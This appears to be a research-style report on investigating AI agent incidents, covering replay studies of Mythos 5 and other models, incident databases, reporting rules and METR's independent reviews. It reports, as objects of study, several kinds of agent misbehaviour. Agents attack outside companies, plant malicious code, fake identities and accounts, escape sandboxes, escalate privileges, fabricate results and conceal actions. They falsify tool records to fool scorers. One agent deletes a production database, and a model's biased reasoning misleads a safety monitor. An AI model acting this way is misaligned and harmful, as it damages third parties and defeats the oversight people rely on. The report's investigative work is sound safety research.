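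Anthropic also compared how Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence during the run and in isolation. Fresh copies of the model, shown each tool output by itself, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap may be justified, because the prompt in the run included a statement that there was no internet access, which the fresh copies did not see, and because outputs in a realistic exercise can also look real.

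However, the prompt can't explain why the model's answers changed during the run. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero, although the prompt hadn't changed and there was more evidence that the internet was real.

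Mythos 5's answers also depended on who seemed to be reading them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. At 234 actions, the model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, but an activation verbalizer produced text about a real environment at 44 of them. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

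Anthropic drew two alignment findings from these results and similar ones for the other models. The first is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify the model's actions. The second is recklessness, which means continuing to pursue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that in July it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Yet it still puts the most trust in the chain of thought and in answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The replays contributed more to the new diagnosis, since they measured what the model did when the evidence changed.

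Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. Monitors usually do better with the reasoning, as OpenAI found in 2025, but here it led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Different causes in the same kind of test

Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation, because it had recognised that its target was a real company. The model engaged with the company's site in about two-thirds of replays, whether or not a record showing a years-old business was added. A notice on the site that access wasn't permitted lowered this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. A firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had assumed it was authorised and hadn't checked. Training that model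 to recognise the real internet would therefore have done little good.

In July, Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but it still gave the internal research model credit for stopping when it recognised a real company. When researchers later reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop was probably luck.

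### The re-enactments

A replay starts from a run that is already going wrong. Anthropic also built simulated exercises from scratch to see how often models get into such situations by themselves. In these, a second AI model, called the auditor, invents the environment, writes the tool results and plays any people the agent meets. One set reproduced the conditions of the incidents, with a flag that the agent could reach only by going outside the permitted scope.

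Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic's definition of such actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 75% to 87%, but the design of the test is a bigger source of uncertainty. The auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and the agent can't succeed within the rules, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do such things in ordinary use.

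In every run with a severely harmful action, Mythos 5 had concluded that some or all of the scenario was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. The re-enactments are good evidence that Mythos 5 will do harmful things when it thinks the victims aren't real. But because the re-enactments were in fact simulations, they can't show how often it would mistake real victims for simulated ones.

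A second set of exercises used ordinary software tasks that the agent couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This is causal evidence that training on flawed rewards can make a model willing to attack an outside company, though nobody has shown that such rewards caused the Claude incidents.

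### What training contributed

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, though it rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Its tests had not shown how severe this recklessness could be. None had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution.

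Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of reinforcement learning episodes and didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against a reward having directly taught them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

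Anthropic probably made matters worse late in development by its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included early forms of tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these tasks out and penalised the model for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it despite its slightly worse alignment scores, which it now considers a mistake.

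In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This is close to the retraining test needed to support a claim about training, although Anthropic describes only one such model.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

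UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so a mistaken connection can't explain what happened there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the discovery to July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software developer and used fake accounts to push for its approval. The developer never approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

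The environment had faults here too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of AISI's exercises prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. In the most serious run, it had first tried permitted methods and failed. Most of the agents in the Claude incidents were similarly stuck when they turned to outside targets, as were many of OpenAI's. Being stuck on a task therefore probably contributed in AISI's exercises as well.

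AISI published its own analysis of the worst run on October 23, the same day as Anthropic's. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the scaffold's summary of the run so far, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns. With about four additions, Mythos 5 mostly said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

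In the PyPI case, one clear statement that a host was real was enough to stop the original plan. The results may differ because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just read, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary that was soon many turns back. The fading effect of the scope reminder also suggests that position matters, but nobody has tested both positions in the same run.

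The scaffold's original summary had also described real people with words like "persona" and "sim", presenting an earlier guess as fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much it contributed. Replaying the run with both the original and the corrected summaries would show this.

The researchers also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the developer was real. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the developer's project. A real developer who uses Claude would have such a file too, so the file is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). In 34%, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable and the developer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured a simulated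 developer, which they see as a sign of "motivated reasoning" to finish the task.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks. The developer was real, so anyone arguing otherwise would have had to use bad arguments. A habit of assuming simulations, which Anthropic suspects training may have created, would produce the same pattern. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart with an exercise in which it is convenient for the system to be real, for instance because the agent can skip a tedious step if the system is live. A model with the habit would still call the system simulated, while a model that reasons towards finishing its task would start arguing that it was real.

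### Better training or better recognition of tests

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better, but they disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

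Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate of attempts fell much more from Mythos 5 to its successors than it did in Anthropic's re-enactments.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic's re-enactments) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI's scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
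| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The figures differ partly because AISI's covers only the final stage of an attack, while Anthropic's includes acts such as faking an identity. Some of the low rates also reflect obstacles rather than restraint. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mainly cited practical difficulty as its reason for stopping and might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

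Suspecting a test may have lowered the newer models' rates too. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models would show the same restraint if they saw no sign of a test.

Anthropic's retraining experiment is inconclusive because it measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Tasks that reward a model for accepting failure may also teach it to recognise tests with no permitted solution. Better training and better recognition would then both explain the improvement, which might not carry over to deployment.

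The recorded incidents are better evidence for Anthropic's view because what the models read came from the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. But Anthropic sampled only one turn, and the newer models may still have suspected a test. Opus 5 also almost never held back at the corresponding point in the internal research model's run.

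To decide the question, researchers would have to change the models' awareness of being tested and see whether their behaviour changes. They could look for a pattern of activations that accompanies the recognition of an alignment test, suppress it as each model works through AISI's scenarios, and measure

P(attack | Mythos 5, awareness suppressed) − P(attack | Mythos 5.1, awareness suppressed)

If the difference between the two models' attack rates stays near 60 percentage points, Mythos 5.1's restraint doesn't depend on recognising the test. If Mythos 5.1 starts attacking about as often as Mythos 5, recognition accounts for most of the improvement. Mythos 5.1's attack rate matters most, because Mythos 5 rarely suspected an alignment test. Thirty runs of Mythos 5.1 without an attack would rule out a rate above about 10%.

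The researchers would need to confirm that the suppression worked, for example by asking Mythos 5.1 afterwards what the exercise was for. They would also need to make the usual comparison with an unrelated pattern and check that the model still refused plainly harmful requests, in case they had removed its caution along with its suspicion.

AISI could run a simpler experiment, without access to the weights, by telling Mythos 5 that the exercise tests its alignment. If its attack rate then fell from 60% to almost nothing, recognizing a test would be enough on its own to produce the newer models' results. If the rate hardly changed, test awareness would be a much less convincing explanation for those results.

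Both organisations have arranged for METR to examine their evidence. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it. The plan Anthropic described in July also included permission to sample from the models involved, so METR could repeat the replays itself. The outside investigators couldn't do this with OpenAI's main model.

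## Incident databases, reporting duties and independent investigators

Few agent incidents get as much scrutiny as the Hugging Face break-in or the Claude cybersecurity incidents. Most leave only a news story, an entry in a public database or a form that a company sent to a regulator. These records help investigators find cases and notice recurring failures, but they rarely contain enough to tell whether the fault lay in the weights, the prompt, the scaffold or the environment.

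### How the databases collect and code cases

The AI Incident Database groups news reports and official releases about the same event under one numbered incident. Anyone can submit a report, and by September 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1697. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, which covers much more than agents. Two of five entries on the front page that month concerned police officers who had used a licence-plate reader system to track women, and neither headline suggests that the software malfunctioned.

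The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which scans reputable news media. An event counts as an incident if an AI system led to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of human rights, and as a hazard if harm was only possible. Each entry has an AI-generated summary and a short reason for the label.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs a scheme for sharing incidents that companies don't want to publicise. A company submits a report, and other members receive a version without identifying details. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS therefore suits a case like EchoLeak, in which somebody hid instructions in an email, better than one in which an agent deletes a database with no attacker involved.

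To compare cases, editors also have to sort them into categories. The AI Incident Database hosts several sets of categories because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same event differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none covers the whole database. One set covers the system's goal, its technology and the probable technical failure, with each label marked "known" or "potential". Another, from MIT, covers whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional and whether it happened before or after deployment.

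The MIT categories wouldn't help much with the agent that deleted the company's orders. The agent intended to delete some tables, but the label "intentional" leaves unclear whether it knew they were the production tables. If an editor names the AI as the cause, the record omits the credential and the missing approval step.

### One deletion as a database entry

The AI Incident Database lists press coverage of the agent that deleted PocketOS's production database. An entry built from that coverage can include some information on all four parts, but not enough to test any of them.

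| Part | What the coverage establishes or reports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which model the agent ran on | Whether another model would have done the same |
| Prompt | The agent listed safety rules it had broken | The full instructions and the exact request |
| Scaffold | Cursor ran the agent | Whether an approval step failed or didn't exist |
| Environment | A token from an unrelated file worked on production, and one call also removed the backups | Who gave the token that power, and why |

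The entry is most informative about the environment, because a founder can see a token and a cloud provider's settings without special access. Anyone relying on such entries would probably conclude that most agent incidents come from bad credentials and missing backups. That may be true, but the entries would show the same pattern if the model's weights mattered just as much and nobody outside the developer could check them.

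### Why press counts give no rates

The number of entries about agents that delete data depends on much more than how dangerous the agents are. Roughly,

entries = runs × P(incident per run) × P(the press reports it) × P(an editor adds it)

Only the second factor, the chance that a run causes an incident, measures the risk. Suppose that in one year agents make 10 million runs, 1 in 100,000 deletes something important, and the press covers 5% of those cases. There are then 100 deletions and 5 stories. The next year agents make 100 million runs, the risk per run halves, and the press covers 10% of cases, so there are 500 deletions and 50 stories. If the database's editors add every story, new entries per year rise tenfold even though each run is half as risky.

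Entry dates can also mislead. In September 2026, editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant to the database, based on a television station's story from October 2022. A chart of entries by the month they were added would make a burst of editing look like a rise in incidents.

Report numbers in the database had reached 7977 by then, so if the numbering has few gaps, an average incident has between four and five reports. Reporters often work from the same source, so several reports of a claim don't necessarily confirm it. Suppose a founder is five times as likely to post a claim if it is true as if it is false, which gives the post a likelihood ratio of 5. Ten articles that repeat the post leave the ratio at 5, whereas ten independent witnesses of the same quality would give a ratio of 5¹⁰, nearly 10 million. Live Science and PC Gamer both based headlines on the PocketOS agent's confession,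 which doesn't make the confession more reliable.

Repetition can also create extra entries. On August 10, 2026, the OECD's monitor logged *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* and *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*. Both describe how agents hacked outside organisations and how Congress reacted. The first names OpenAI and Anthropic and gives potential dangers as the reason for its label. The second also names Meta and refers to direct harm. A researcher who counted entries would find two events, although there had been several separate break-ins, and might classify one of the two as only a hazard.

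### What can be learned from many cases

Sidhu and colleagues, in a July 2026 workshop paper, divide incident analysis into two kinds. One kind, single-incident causal analysis, reconstructs what happened and why. As examples, they cite the framework by Ezell and colleagues and work by Mylius, who had language models propose causes from incident reports and arranged those causes in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harm and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could have caused it. A fault tree built from a press report is a list of hypotheses. An engineer can use it to identify a missing approval step as something to check for, but not to estimate how often the deletion would have happened with that step in place.

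Cross-incident analysis looks for patterns across many cases, such as recurring kinds of harm or risks that developers hadn't expected. The cases must be comparable, but Sidhu and colleagues find that definitions, categories and reporting forms all differ. They also ask when one incident ends and another begins. Most people would call the attack on Hugging Face one incident, although about 700 OpenAI agents joined it. Anthropic also treated four runs of Opus 4.7 against the same company as one incident. A database that counted runs would give very different totals from one that counted victims.

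The reporting form that Sidhu and colleagues propose lists suspected factors, including "model issue", "system issue" and "deployment context", and lets the reporter tick as many as apply. This avoids forcing a single cause on every case. But if 40 of 100 reports tick "model issue", customers may have written most of those and developers most of the rest, and the figure would then reflect who reported as much as it reflects the models. Analysts should at least break the figure down by type of reporter, and count tested factors separately from suspected ones.

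Their discussion of monitoring covers only deployed systems. The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 happened in testing, so a database with the same scope would omit them.

### What four sets of rules demand

Companies have to report some incidents to governments. The table compares Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The reporting triggers are abbreviated.

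| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Root-cause analysis? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Market surveillance authority where it happened | The provider must investigate, and can file an incomplete report first | Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
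| EU code of practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, including inputs and failed safeguards | Voluntary code; the Act's own duty to report has applied since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | No, only a short plain statement | Start date 1 January 2026 |
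| RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No | Start date 1 January 2027 |

California's four kinds of incident are injury or death caused by tampering with or stealing a frontier model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death from loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the deception category lets California require a report before anyone is harmed.

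Most of these rules wouldn't apply to the company that lost its orders. Nobody was injured, a coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system, and nothing suggests that the model deceived its developer. The code could apply only if the loss amounted to serious harm to property.

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. Nobody died, but agents falsified tool records to fool a scorer. OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, not deception, so California's exception might not apply. A lawyer for the company could still argue that the scorer didn't exist and that trying to fool it didn't raise the risk of catastrophe. The code fits better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. However, it was written mainly for models that companies put on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in the attack.

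Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, identifies the problem as serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed this problem with voluntary guidance. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which the government calls super intelligence agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers the test incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not anyone outside the developer suffered harm.

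The guidance asks for more causal work than either state law does. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, carry out a root-cause analysis and strengthen their controls before the agents resume work. They can also report near-misses. A White House task force went further and said developers must disclose incidents immediately. An official is now designing the process.

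Deciding whether an event is a control incident can require a causal finding. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, for example through a hidden instruction on a web page. Suppose the database agent had read a file containing such an instruction. The deletion would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident if the instruction caused it, but a control incident if the agent would have deleted the tables anyway. Only replays with the instruction removed would show which, and nobody will have run them on the first day, so the form should allow "unknown".

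### Fast reports and slow causes

Authorities want reports within days so that they can warn others, but establishing a well-supported cause takes longer. Anthropic needed about six weeks and many replays to revise its first diagnosis of the Claude incidents. If the law had required a final cause within 15 days, the record would contain only that first diagnosis.

Staged reporting deals with this by collecting different information at different times. In the European Commission's draft form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, reporters first give what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the definitive root cause to a final report. The EU code likewise calls for updates while an incident is open and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Sidhu and colleagues add that reporters should mark facts as known, estimated or unknown, and that one identifier should link all the reports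 on an incident. Their form has a separate box for what the system did, with the instruction to "avoid causal explanations".

For the database agent, the reports might contain the following, with the replay figures invented as before.

| Report | Statement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | The agent deleted the production tables with an administrator's login | Known |
| First | The agent recognised the server as production | Unknown |
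| Follow-up | The scaffold required no approval for deletions | Known |
| Final | Naming the test server lowers deletions from 30% to 10% in replays | Estimated |

This protects an investigator from guessing, but a first report can still do damage if it names a wrong cause and nobody reads the correction. When a later report revises the cause, regulators and database maintainers should replace the earlier one and keep the old version visible so readers can see what changed.

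Reporting deadlines also don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and that the department learned of it in early October, which police criticised as a delay of roughly two months. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would have allowed most of that delay. Automated monitors can't be the only source of reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents.

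Early reporting and causal analysis can also conflict when a company updates the model at once to stop further harm and loses the evidence in the old version. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Companies can usually stop the harm and preserve the evidence by switching the agent off and storing an exact copy of the weights, prompt and scaffold.

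### METR's proposal

None of these reporting rules gives outsiders a way to check the cause a company reports. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which calls on AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones.

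The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first is about the nature of the misbehaviour. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. Investigators should also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

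The second group of questions concerns root causes: whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. The last is easy to neglect because a company can stop an incident from recurring by cutting off the model's internet access while leaving the disposition in its weights.

METR asks for the access investigators need to answer these questions. Complete transcripts or environments let them reconstruct the event. Running the models lets them replay it and test how the models respond to worse temptations. Staff can explain who knew what, and why a safeguard was off. To find out how often similar acts occurred in training, investigators would classify the training data using a language model prompted with a description of the behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR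 also proposes retraining the model without parts of the data.

The outside researchers in the Hugging Face case had transcripts but no access to the main model or the training data, so they could answer much of the first group of questions but almost none of the second. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests doing narrower ones first, as in staged reporting.

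### The 44 incidents

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report documents 44 incidents in which, according to The Decoder, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents escaped sandboxes, gave themselves greater privileges, fabricated results and tried to hide what they had done.

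These cases are good evidence that such behaviour isn't limited to one developer. They also suggest that a press-based database misses many incidents, because agents working inside a company can misbehave without a customer or reporter finding out. But 44, like the number of entries in a database, is a count and doesn't show how often incidents happen. To calculate a rate, METR would need the number of runs each company searched and the share of incidents the search caught. Without those figures, a company with careful monitoring might look worse than one that hardly looked.

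Saying that an agent acted "deliberately" is also a conclusion about causes. If an agent hides what it did, that is fairly strong evidence that it knew its action was unwanted. A fabricated result could have a more innocent cause, such as a model filling a gap with plausible numbers, so investigators would need to apply the same tests as in any other case before counting it as misalignment.

### How aviation keeps investigators independent

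After a plane crash, the NTSB runs the investigation and can subpoena evidence. The manufacturer takes part because its engineers know the aircraft, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. Under international rules, investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days and try to finish within a year.

After the Hugging Face investigation, Fortune reports, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation the way OpenAI had. Fortune itself calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

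The power to compel evidence may matter even more for AI agent incidents than for plane crashes. Investigators can secure wreckage at the crash site, but most of the evidence about an agent is on the developer's own servers, and some of it can be lost when logs expire. An agency would also need people who can interpret a training run, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

Aviation also collects reports of close calls that no investigator would otherwise hear about. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to a database. NASA has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The regulator also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person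 reported it within ten days. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to calculate incident rates either, but they include details that people would leave out if they feared a fine.

A similar scheme would help in the case of the engineer who left an administrator's credential in a readable file. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors can learn from a candid incident report what a company knew and when. Companies therefore take on more legal risk when they write reports that are more useful for preventing the next incident. A rule like the one that keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits could protect the causal analysis of an AI incident but leave the underlying logs open to the courts, so that companies couldn't hide facts by putting them in a safety report.

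### Who controls the evidence

Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some material could help malicious actors and that other material, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Transcripts of a break-in may contain working attacks, stolen passwords and the victims' data. Outsiders can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

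That is a reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but not a reason to let the company decide what investigators may conclude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR and assessed Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto makes favourable reviews weaker evidence even if the company seldom uses it, because readers can't see the reviews it blocked. If 4 of 10 reviews were critical and a company suppressed 2 of the critical ones, readers would see 2 critical reviews out of 8, or 25% instead of 40%.

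Anthropic gave up the veto in October, when it began giving six METR researchers roughly the access its own risk staff have. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. Readers can then at least learn that something is missing and get METR's informed opinion on whether it matters.

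These terms don't settle whether METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. It argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. METR discloses these ties and says that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Refusing payment from the company under review, as Redwood Research did in the Hugging Face case, removes one conflict of interest, but reviewers can still have friends at the company or want to be invited back.

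Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But METR's presence at Anthropic depends on the company's consent, while a bank can't remove its examiners over findings it dislikes. Until a law changes that, outside investigators of an agent incident should report who chose the questions, what evidence they requested but didn't get, and who could have stopped publication.
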